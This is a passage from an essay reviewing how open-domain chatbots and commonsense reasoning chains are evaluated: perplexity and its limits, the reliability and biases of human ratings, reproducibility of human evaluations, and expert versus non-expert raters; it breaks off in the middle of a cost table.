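The strongest evidence about perplexity in dialog supports its use as a measure of quality. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) describe Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. They trained versions that differed in size, design and length of training, measured how well each predicted human replies, and had crowdworkers rate the replies each wrote.

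The workers answered up to two questions about each reply. They first judged whether it made sense in context, and the instructions told them to use common sense. If it did, they then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, when someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is sensible but would suit many other conversations. A reply about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. A chatbot's overall score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

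Adiwardana and colleagues included the second question to catch dull chatbots. They built a program called GenericBot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, below DialoGPT's 51%.

Perplexity tracked the ratings very closely. On 1,477 fixed conversations, R² was 0.93 for sensibleness and 0.94 for specificity. In free conversations with the workers, R² was 0.93 for SSA. These are correlations of about 0.96 or 0.97 in absolute value, far above the 0.85 that Reiter calls high. The result surprised Adiwardana and colleagues, who knew how badly BLEU had done. It is also a reason not to infer from Li and colleagues' footnote that perplexity shares BLEU's failings.

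Meena's results bear on premise 1, the claim that no metric tests for commonsense correctness. The workers used common sense to judge the replies, and perplexity correlated closely with their judgments. But this correlation held for averages over many short, sociable exchanges, which is very different from checking whether one particular reasoning chain makes sense.

The study is limited because every point on its graph is a version of Meena, trained on the same conversations and using the same decoding method. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU could rank similar translation systems well but misjudge one of a different kind. Adiwardana and colleagues also had people rate other chatbots, including Mitsuku and Cleverbot, but these rely on retrieval or hand-written rules, and the graph shows their human ratings as horizontal lines, without perplexities.

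*Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots* (2021) uses perplexity as its automatic metric and cites the Meena study as having shown a strong correlation "among numerous state-of-the-art chatbots", although the study showed it only among versions of one chatbot.

### Same perplexity, different conversations

Meena's conversation improved considerably without any change in perplexity. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues then changed the decoding so that the chatbot chose each token from the 40 most probable ones, which raised the score to 74%. About a third of the conversations still contained repetition towards the end, and a simple rule that discards repetitive replies brought the score to 79%. Together, the two changes closed half of the gap between Meena and people.

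*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about BlenderBot, Facebook's rival to Meena. It reports that two models with the same perplexity can give vastly different results if their decoding differs. Reply length mattered a great deal to raters, who found short replies dull and took long ones as a sign that the chatbot was waffling and not listening. The researchers gained some control over length by setting a minimum, which does not affect perplexity because it applies only when the chatbot generates a reply.

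When Roller and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would rather talk to at length, 75% chose BlenderBot over Meena. *LEGOEval* (2021), which presents a toolkit for running such comparisons, repeated the test and got 72%. The version of BlenderBot in the repeat has roughly the same size and design as Meena. The two chatbots learned from different data, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable, and a developer choosing between them would have had to ask people. For the same reason, the preference doesn't prove that perplexity would have picked the wrong chatbot.

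Hashimoto and colleagues measured how a change in decoding affects a chatbot's replies. They trained a model on 37 million pairs of comments and responses from Reddit, and had 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each of 100 human and 100 machine replies was. A program then used the ratings to predict which replies came from the machine. The quality score is twice the program's error rate, so 0 means the program classified every reply correctly and 1 means it did no better than chance.

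At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the quality score was 0.56. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the score to 0.92, meaning that the ratings hardly distinguished the machine's replies from human ones. Hashimoto and colleagues then let the program use both the ratings and the probability that the model gave to each reply, which exposes human replies that the model would almost never produce. This diversity score fell from 1.00 at a temperature of 1 to 0.57 at 0.7. The lower temperature improved individual replies but reduced their variety, as in the example where a temperature of 0.7 more than doubles the share of "I don't know".

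They conclude that human ratings capture quality but miss a lack of diversity, while perplexity captures diversity but misses a lack of quality. For instance, a chatbot that copies sentences from its training data could satisfy every rater but would predict new conversations badly. This is also a problem for premise 3, because people who judge replies one by one can't see everything that matters in a conversation.

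Reporting both measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues criticise researchers who compute perplexity from a model's full range of probabilities but have people rate only its most probable outputs. The chatbot in the "I don't know" example would do well on both measures, because it predicts people's replies perfectly and raters would accept most of its answers as sensible. A reader might conclude that its answers are varied and good, when it gives the same answer every time.

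Adewumi, Adeyemi and colleagues (2022), in *AfriWOZ*, trained three kinds of chatbot in six African languages and, following the Meena study, used perplexity as their only automatic metric. They acknowledged that its relation to human judgement is "not always straightforward", but they ran the full human evaluation only on the chatbot with the lowest perplexity, a version of DialoGPT. The chatbots kept their default tokenizers, so their perplexities may not have been comparable.

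Perplexity on human replies is therefore a good guide when a developer compares versions of one model and keeps the decoding fixed, so premise 2 is wrong about perplexity in that setting. The premise is better supported when systems differ in their decoding, rules or training data, as they usually do when researchers compare their system with someone else's.

### The likelihood trap

Using perplexity to score a system's own replies is riskier. Zhang and colleagues tested the common-sense assumption that more probable text is better. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the first 20 words of various texts and had it write continuations. Then 146 crowdworkers rated 100 of the continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities.

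The ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. These are three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu. Their perplexities are calculated assuming the study's standard length of 30 tokens.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of letters and unrelated names | −229 | about 2,070 |
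| A sensible remark about the company's excuses | −86 | about 18 |
| The opening of the complaint, repeated | −23 | about 2 |

The turning point was at a log-probability of about −58, or a perplexity of about 7. A scoring rule that ranks the lowest perplexity first would place the repetition above the sensible remark.

Meena had a similar problem in conversation. To write a reply, it sampled several candidates and kept the most probable one. Choosing from 20 candidates instead of taking the first raised its SSA by about 10 percentage points, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, which searches directly for the most probable reply. When asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena produced ten variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean" and "Why don't you like the ocean?" All ten had higher probability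 scores than any of the sampled replies, one of which was about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii.

This problem mainly affects systems that search for probable text. When Zhang and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2 according to its own probabilities, fewer than 0.5% of the samples were probable enough to be past the point where ratings start to fall. Among the rest, more probable text generally got better ratings. Perplexity could therefore help to filter out gibberish, as long as evaluators don't assume that the reply with the lowest perplexity is the best.

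Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. In information theory, the information in a text is its negative log-probability, so a less predictable text carries more information. They hypothesize that people expect a text to carry close to the average amount of information for its kind, an average called the entropy. A text with far more is hard to follow, and one with far less is boring.

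In the earlier example, answers carry 4.37 units of information on average. Each specific answer carries 4.61, slightly above the average, while "I don't know" carries 2.30, three standard deviations below it. Choosing the most probable answer would therefore produce "I don't know", while choosing one with a typical amount of information could produce any of the specific answers.

Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories and news summaries, with five people rating each text. Stories within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the others, and the worst-rated stories mostly carried too little information. The study didn't include dialog, though the same pattern would explain Meena's replies about the ocean. Even if the pattern holds for dialog, a typical amount of information doesn't guarantee a good reply, since "The umbrella gets wet, so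 you stay dry" may carry about as much information as a correct explanation.

Perplexity is no better at scoring answers from more recent models. For *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answered the same set of requests, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer to each. Perplexity agreed with GPT-4.1's choice for 49% of coding requests, 48% of creative writing requests and 51% of mathematics requests, which is about what chance would give. Kim and Yang counted the answer with the higher perplexity as the winner, which seems backwards, but with results so close to 50%, reversing the rule would hardly help.

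This test covers only one pair of models, and its judge is a model rather than a person. But Kim and Yang also compared perplexity with the share of correct answers, which doesn't depend on a judge. Across 273 combinations of model and test, the correlation was 0.22, so the models tended to do slightly better where their reasoning had *higher* perplexity.

### Low perplexity and wrong answers

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can get an answer wrong while its perplexity on the correct answer stays close to the minimum. The proof uses a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. It applies to decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, that encode token positions in one of the usual ways. It also assumes that the model always writes its most probable token,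 and that there is some infinite string whose first *n* digits it can copy confidently and correctly for any *n*.

The argument starts with a long string that the model copies correctly. One digit of the string is then changed. By an earlier theorem about such Transformers, this change has almost no effect on the model's output probabilities if the string is long enough, so the model still writes out the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. Perplexity averages over all the digits, so the effect of this one mistake approaches zero as the strings get longer.

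Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to every correct digit except one, to which it gives 0.01. Over 1,000 digits, the mistake raises its perplexity from 1.010 to 1.015. Over ten digits, the same mistake raises it from 1.01 to 1.60. The proof is therefore a stronger reason to distrust perplexity for long reasoning chains than for chat replies of eight or nine words. In a long explanation, a single misplaced "not" could ruin the argument but barely change the perplexity.

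The proof shows that such strings exist but not how common they are. Veličković and colleagues checked the effect on a small Transformer they trained for the task and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. They compared strings of all 0s with strings that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the models became less likely to copy the final 1, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string got closer. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

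Averaging isn't the only problem. Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is, and it punishes confident mistakes heavily. For a model that chooses between two answers, is right a share *a* of the time and always gives its choice a probability *c*,

log-perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65, while one that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01. A developer who chose between them by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. That might be reasonable if the developer cares whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but people who rate a chatbot's replies usually see only the words, not the probabilities.

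Veličković and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy after every 100 of the 5,000 training steps. The training strings had at most 16 digits. On new strings of similar length, perplexity predicted accuracy very well (the correlation between its logarithm and a measure of accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

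The Meena chatbot learned from social media conversations, and its perplexity measured how well it predicted more of them. This is the easier case, because the test data resembled the training data. A phone assistant whose users make up their own commands would more often face inputs unlike its training data, and for those inputs a low perplexity is weaker evidence that its replies are good.

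## What human ratings measure and how reliable they are

The case for human evaluation, including most of the evidence against BLEU and perplexity, assumes that people can judge correctness. Arabshahi and colleagues make this assumption without stating it. Whether it holds depends partly on what researchers ask people to do.

### Scales, comparisons and error labels

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) compared the main ways of asking people to rate chatbots in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Their pilot included CEM, a chatbot trained to give empathetic replies. It answered "I am sure you will do great!" when a user asked what it did for work.

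With a numerical scale, raters score a quality such as relevance from 1 to 5. This reply would probably get a 1 for relevance and a 5 for grammar. Raters can also score a whole conversation. The students who talked to CEM gave its conversations an average quality score of 1.1.

In a pairwise comparison, raters see two outputs and choose the better one. When a user asked Blender2, another chatbot in the pilot, what it did for fun, it said that it liked films and video games. Almost anyone would find that more relevant than CEM's reply. But a comparison only ranks the outputs, so the better one may still be poor.

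With error labels, raters answer yes-or-no questions about specific behaviour, such as whether a reply ignores what the user just said, is insulting, or contradicts common knowledge. For CEM's reply, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the other two.

Finch and colleagues' ABC-Eval has 16 labels, which raters apply to every reply in a conversation. In an early pilot, raters handled between four and nine labels at a time and agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18. With at most four labels at a time, alpha rose to 0.49. Much of that rise came from a change of raters, since alpha among graduate-level raters alone rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The final version also has a training session for each task, in which raters label three specially written conversations and see explanations of their mistakes. Raters who make too many mistakes on the third conversation can't continue.

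The main study covered 400 conversations with four chatbots, and a second rater judged 100 of them. Raters agreed more on most ABC-Eval labels than on most scales or comparisons. Agreement was about the same for scales and comparisons, except that raters agreed more on which of two conversations was better overall than on how good a conversation was from 1 to 5. Finch and colleagues describe rater training only for the labels, so some of the labels' advantage may come from the training rather than the format.

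The labels were also better at predicting how users had rated their own conversations. The label for contradicting common knowledge, which raters applied to roughly 15–20% of the chatbots' replies, was one of the strongest predictors. This label is narrower than commonsense correctness, because a chain that leaves out a necessary step doesn't contradict anything and so wouldn't be labeled.

Comparisons took about 4 minutes per conversation, against 15 for the final set of labels, but they were bad at telling the chatbots apart. With samples of matching size, no comparison showed a significant difference in more than two of the six pairs of chatbots. Scoring the quality of each reply from 1 to 5 showed significant differences in four pairs, but scoring whole conversations showed a difference in only one.

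Comparing whole answers can rank quality more accurately than scoring them against detailed criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared some answers in pairs and scored others against detailed lists of criteria. The rankings from the comparisons had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rankings from the criteria. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the scoring.

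The intended order came from the prompts, so it is not an independent standard, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience had approved the method. The two studies may differ because it is easy to define ignoring a question but hard to list everything that makes legal advice good. Reasoning chains have some faults that are easy to define and others that are hard to define. Raters can check for a contradiction with a yes-or-no question, but they have to judge the whole chain to decide whether its steps are sufficient.

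### What averaging does

The lawyers' individual choices were much less accurate than their combined ranking. They favoured the answer intended to be better only 67% of the time, but each task had about 51 choices, so many of the mistakes cancelled out.

The effect is easy to calculate if each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error. Let T be the variance of true quality across the chains and E the variance of one rater's errors. One rater's reliability is then ρ = T / (T + E). Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, which gives a reliability of T / (T + E/k). In terms of ρ, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

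reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, three raters together have a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56, and ten have 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters. This explains how two halves of Liu and colleagues' panel could rank chatbot replies almost identically even though individual raters agreed only moderately.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long generated texts. The median number of raters was three.

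Adding raters reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose half of the variance raters share comes from quality and half from a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for confident wording. The table compares this case with one without shared bias.

| Raters | Reliability | Correlation with true quality, no shared bias | Correlation with true quality, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
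| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Without the bias, the correlation between ratings and true quality is the square root of the reliability, but with the bias it can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. For a metric, that would be near the bottom of the range that Reiter calls medium. Reliability is the same in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at agreement can't tell whether the bias is present.

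People's mistakes in everyday reasoning seem to be more than random slips. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered some problems twice, and getting one wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84. This alone doesn't show that people share the same mistakes, because ten people could each persistently make a different one, and averaging would still remove most of the error. The evidence for shared biases comes from experiments that vary something irrelevant to quality and check whether the ratings change.

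### Style, labels and expectations

An earlier study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), suggested that raters may look at the wrong things. In it, 780 crowdworkers each read five texts, drawn from stories, news articles and recipes, and judged whether a person or a program had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the program was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

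The researchers then analysed 150 of the raters' explanations. About 47% of the points they made concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Raters cited the same features, including formality and spelling mistakes, as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best, with no significant gain for any one type of text.

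The raters could have judged quality well and still failed to identify the author, since GPT-3's recipes might have been as good as people's. Agreement was close to zero, so the raters didn't share many mistakes about particular texts. They did share a tendency to guess "human", which they did about two-thirds of the time, and a focus on form, where language models are strongest.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites a study in which readers could not tell AI poems from those of acclaimed poets, and preferred the AI poems. In the paper's own experiment, 556 people read pairs of passages that retold a trivial incident on a bus in a given style, such as a sonnet or a dream, and chose the passage they thought matched the style better. One passage in each pair came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and the other from GPT-4.

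| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No information about authors | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

The passages were identical, so the gap of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels. A larger panel would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Some of the gap may reflect respect for a famous name, because the human label mentioned Queneau. Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, but only on language models. Either way, researchers can easily avoid the problem by hiding who or what wrote each text.

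Users start forming opinions of a chatbot before its first reply. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with one of six language models on three tasks, such as writing a message to a recruiter. Beforehand, a web page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

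Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion. The quality of the work had almost no effect, with coefficients (apparently standardised) of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires, neither significant. Whether the model had met the person's expectations was a stronger predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. This comparison is a little unfair to the users, because "it met my expectations" and "my opinion went up" both come from the same person and would tend to move together anyway. The experiment also asked for impressions of a model, which are vaguer than verdicts on a particular chain. But many dialog studies collect impressions from users, and those ratings partly reflect what the users heard beforehand.

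### Faults that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on reasoning chains. The researchers had a model write chains leading to moral verdicts on 400 social situations, each with a picture. They left some chains intact and planted a fault in the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one chain, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

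| Chain | Said it had an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but overlooked most of the missing steps. This makes their ratings less reliable for commonsense correctness, which requires that no necessary step is missing. References and yes-or-no labels don't test this well either. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unaltered chains written by models.

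A majority vote would miss more gaps than a single rater. If three people independently judge a chain with a gap and each has a 39.4% chance of noticing it, at least two of them will notice it only 34% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel would notice it even less often. The ratings still have some use, because people objected to chains with a gap far more often than to intact ones. A researcher with many raters could treat a chain as suspect when, say, a quarter of them object, but would have to set that threshold using chains whose faults are already known.

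Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made people less likely to report an error. They multiplied the odds of a report by about 0.61 compared with neutral wording, so if half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. The estimate includes intact chains, so confident wording may make people less likely to object whether or not the reasoning is correct. It had no measurable effect on trust, so a trust rating wouldn't reveal the problem.

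People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). Agreement may have made them less careful, or finding an error may have led them to reject the verdict. If agreement does make readers less careful, CLUE's users were especially badly placed to check its chains, because they had stated the conclusion themselves. However, Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a hard case, and people may be better at finding errors in reasoning about everyday matters such as umbrellas.

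The evidence on length is less clear. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests model judges in several languages, human raters comparing two responses in Hindi judged the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time. The longer responses may often have been more relevant, and only an experiment that adds words without adding content could show whether length itself swayed the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports no preference for flattery, with people choosing flattering responses only about half the time, as they would by chance.

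Researchers can test raters' ability to find errors before relying on their ratings. For *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), candidates had to say whether a model's solutions to six mathematics problems were correct and, if not, which step went wrong. Only those who got at least five right, including the one easier problem, took part in the main study. A similar test for chains of everyday reasoning would need some chains with agreed faults, like the one in which the umbrella gets wet and so the user stays dry.

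Attention and accuracy decline over long sessions, so *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) limited participants to ten questions, or 20 to 30 minutes. Nine of the ten answers were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 90%. A fair test needs enough sound reasoning chains to identify participants who reject everything.

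### Repeating a human evaluation

If ratings measure something stable, another laboratory should get similar results from new raters, but often it can't repeat the evaluation. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports a search for earlier human evaluations to repeat, in which only 13% of the papers met the conditions, which included low enough barriers to reproduction.

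Papers still report their human evaluations poorly. Mei and colleagues checked their 284 papers for 20 details, counting any mention of a detail as reporting it. The median paper reported seven, although they expected most studies to need 15 or 16. About 23% of the papers didn't say how many raters took part, 29% gave no information about the raters' backgrounds, and 65% didn't say where they had found them. Fewer than half reported agreement between raters. The review is also inconsistent about its own raters' agreement on yes-or-no questions, giving it as 81% in one place and 73% in another.

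About half of the papers didn't include the instructions to raters, and their wording can change the results. While developing ABC-Eval, Finch and colleagues kept finding mistakes caused by misread guidelines, and they revised the instructions and examples after each pilot.

The ReproHum project has organised repeats of human evaluations in many laboratories. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents its latest results, which cover eight repeats of six experiments. The table compares each original with its first repeat. The variation score measures how far the systems' scores differ between the two, relative to their average. A variation score of up to about 10 is good, and one above about 30 is poor.

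| What raters judged | Raters in the repeat | Variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries are | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | 120 | 4.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 43.5 | 1 of 1 |
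| Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

When new raters repeated the readability test, they gave lower scores to all three sources of text but ranked them in the same order. But when the test of restyled sentences was repeated, the system originally ranked first came last. A second repeat of the test of overall quality reversed the order of its two systems.

The ratings of scientific definitions were reproduced least well, although whether a definition contains an error sounds like the most objective question of the six. In the original evaluation, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between systems almost disappeared. Counting a definition as wrong when at least one rater found an error raised the first system's original rate from 16% to 38%,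 and put all three systems at 78% in the repeat. Two language models given the same task ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters, which suggests that the repeat was the anomaly, unless the models and the original raters shared a bias.

Belz and colleagues also looked for patterns in all the project's results from 2023 to 2025. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had variation scores below 23. Of the nine evaluations that scored below 11, seven gave raters no more than three possible answers. Variation scores averaged 16 for comparisons and 23 for direct ratings, and the two worst results came from asking people to count things in a text. These features tend to occur together, so we can't tell which of them helps. But the results suggest that if a small panel rated on a long scale whether each step in a chain is "sufficient", its ratings would be hard to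 repeat.

### When disagreement is a matter of opinion

Low agreement between raters doesn't necessarily make their ratings bad, because people may really hold different opinions. Mei and colleagues accept this, noting that agreement statistics mix real subjectivity with faults such as unclear instructions. But differences of opinion can't justify disagreement when a question has a correct answer. Clark and colleagues asked raters whether a person or a program had written each text, so when two raters disagreed, at least one was wrong. The same is true of most disagreements about errors in scientific definitions.

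Raters can disagree about commonsense questions because one of them has made a mistake or because the question is ambiguous. A rater who accepts that a wet umbrella is what keeps the user dry has probably read too quickly. But raters who disagree about whether two inches of snow will delay a commute, or about how much a chain of reasoning should spell out, may both be right, because they make different assumptions about what the question leaves unstated.

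Researchers could separate oversights from opinions by pointing out the supposed gap and asking again. Someone who had missed it would often change their answer, while someone who thought the step too obvious to mention would not. Some would change it just to please the researcher, so the test should include chains with no gap. Repeating the question isn't enough, because people repeat their mistakes as well as their opinions.

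Where opinions differ, the average can mislead. If half the raters give a chain 1 and the other half 5, the mean is 3, a score that nobody gave. The Spearman-Brown formula treats this split as error, and adding raters only makes the estimate of the mean more precise. It would be more useful to report the share of people who accept the chain, along with any trait that distinguishes them from the rest, such as where they live.

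Another option is to ask raters what most people would think. ABC-Eval instructs raters who are unsure whether a reply is antisocial to consider whether most people would find it shockingly inappropriate. Raters could similarly judge whether most people would accept a chain, which is closer to commonsense correctness than the rater's own opinion. But raters may guess wrong about what most people think, for example if they come from a city where snow never stops traffic.

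## The costs and biases of expert and non-expert raters

Researchers who distrust ordinary raters often turn to experts, but the word can mean people who know the subject, people who know how the systems behave, or people trained in rating. Examples are a science teacher who rates an explanation of soil erosion, a chatbot developer, and a crowdworker who has practised on marked examples.

Some commonsense judgements depend on knowledge that only certain people have, although judging common sense seems to need no expertise. A chain is commonsense-correct if an ordinary person would accept it, and a meteorologist is no better placed than anyone else to say whether an umbrella keeps people dry. But one command in CLUE's tests asks for a reminder to buy flower bulbs as autumn approaches, because the user wants a pretty garden in spring. A rater who has never gardened may think the reminder comes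 six months too early. Another command asks for a list of the pots on a studio's glaze shelf once an email announces that the gas kiln has fired, and judging that chain takes a potter's knowledge.

Training can help too, because most untrained readers overlook missing steps. Familiarity with the system is the most doubtful advantage, since someone who knows what the system was meant to do can easily fill in a step it left out.

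### Who CLUE's experts were

Arabshahi and colleagues don't describe the "expert evaluators" who checked CLUE's chains or say how many there were. In places the paper mentions only "a human evaluator", so perhaps one person checked each chain. "Expert" probably meant familiar with the system, as it had in the team's study of CORGI. It probably didn't mean technically educated, because the "non-expert" users in the second experiment had studied computing or engineering.

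One chain that the experts accepted suggests how familiarity with CLUE might affect a rater's verdict. The user wants to hear about sales on basketball shoes in order to save money. In CLUE's chain, news of a sale makes the user want to buy something, and people use saved money to buy something. The chain leaves out the obvious link that shoes cost less in a sale, and buying something spends money rather than saving it. To someone who knows CLUE, the chain still qualifies because its two halves end in almost the same phrase. Arabshahi and colleagues defend another accepted chain as a logical proof by the program's own definition, and the experts may have applied the same standard.

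### Skill with CORGI

In the CORGI study, Arabshahi and colleagues did explain who the experts were. Four of the 28 participants were "closely familiar with CORGI and its capabilities". The other 24 were students who had never used it, mostly in engineering or computer science, with some from business and psychology. Each person worked through ten commands in about 20 minutes.

The participants answered CORGI's questions, and a task counted as solved if CORGI could build a proof from the answers. The experts had a success rate of 35.0%, against 15.6% for the novices, probably because they knew that CORGI needed a series of if-then rules leading back from the goal. The knowledge required was often trivial. When CORGI asked how it could know that a home stays dry in a thunderstorm, 40% of the novices gave usable answers such as "If I close the windows". One of the others replied "if the temperature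 is above 80", but surely knew that rain comes in through open windows. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that the experts had better common sense, or that they would have made better raters, since nobody in the study rated a chain.

The researchers also ran the same answers through a version of CORGI that always chose the right rule at each step. The success rate rose to 45.7% for the experts and 21.6% for the novices. The experts were still about twice as successful, so their advantage didn't come mainly from choosing words that CORGI could match.

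The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four experts. If each of them tried all ten tasks, 35% is 14 successes out of 40. One expert who solved all ten tasks and three who did no better than the novices would have had about 15 successes between them. To find out whether familiarity improves judgement, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same finished chains and check their verdicts against chains with known faults.

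### Four groups rating the same chatbots

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compared different groups' ratings of the same 400 conversations. These came from the ABC-Eval study, in which students each talked to some of four chatbots and rated their own conversations. Three other groups then read and rated the transcripts: outside students, workers from the annotation company SurgeHQ, and developers from a university chatbot project who hadn't worked on any of the four chatbots.

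Every rater scored eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency, from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two conversations on each quality. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality, based on conversations that two members of the same group judged.

| | Students who chatted | Outside students | Surge workers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 46 | 8 | 32 | 3 |
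| Conversations scored | 400 | 228 | 400 | 177 |
| Pairs compared | 200 | 193 | 192 | 72 |
| Agreement on scores | – | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement on comparisons | – | −0.15 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The developers agreed with each other most about overall quality, though their perfect agreement on comparisons comes from only 11 pairs. Their alpha for grammar scores was just 0.16. Agreement between groups was mostly low. For overall quality scores, it ranged from 0.23 between the students who chatted and the Surge workers to 0.51 between the developers and the outside students.

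Groups of raters that disagree about single conversations may still agree about which chatbot is better and by how much. To check this for the scores, Finch and colleagues used the effect size Cohen's d, which is the difference between two chatbots' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If one group gives two chatbots averages of 3.5 and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.5. If another group gives them 4.0 and 3.0 with the same standard deviation, d is 1.0. Both groups prefer the first chatbot, but the second group finds twice the difference.

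The developers consistently found larger differences than the other groups. On many qualities, their effect sizes differed from another group's by more than 0.4. When the other three groups gave scores, their effect sizes rarely differed by more than 0.2. Finch and colleagues suggest that the developers gave more extreme ratings where they disagreed with the rest.

Some of the gap between the developers' and the Surge workers' effect sizes is probably noise. If the developers' 177 conversations were spread evenly, they scored about 44 per chatbot, and chance alone could put their effect sizes roughly 0.2 away from the workers'. That doesn't explain a good part of the gap. The developers may have noticed real faults that others missed, or they may have cared too much about faults that users would forgive. The study has no independent measure of quality to settle this. Finch and colleagues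 sensibly advise researchers who want to know what laypeople think of a chatbot not to ask developers.

Changing the group of raters affected the comparisons more than the scores, so a laboratory that relies on comparisons has more reason to keep the same kind of rater from one study to the next.

Taking part in a conversation also seems to affect how raters judge it. The outside students and the Surge workers had not talked to the chatbots, and these two groups found the most similar differences in the chatbots' consistency. Finch and colleagues think that outsiders judge the more objective qualities with less emotional attachment than participants do.

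### The price of a rating

The Surge workers received $0.60 for scoring a conversation on all eight qualities. One rating for each of the 400 conversations therefore cost $240. The other two groups that read transcripts received $0.50, so the developers cost slightly less than the Surge workers.

They look even cheaper when the budget accounts for reliability. The table shows how many raters each group would need for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80. These numbers come from the Spearman-Brown formula, with each group's alpha for overall quality taken as the reliability of a single rater.

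| Group | Raters needed | Ratings needed | Cost | Ratings collected |
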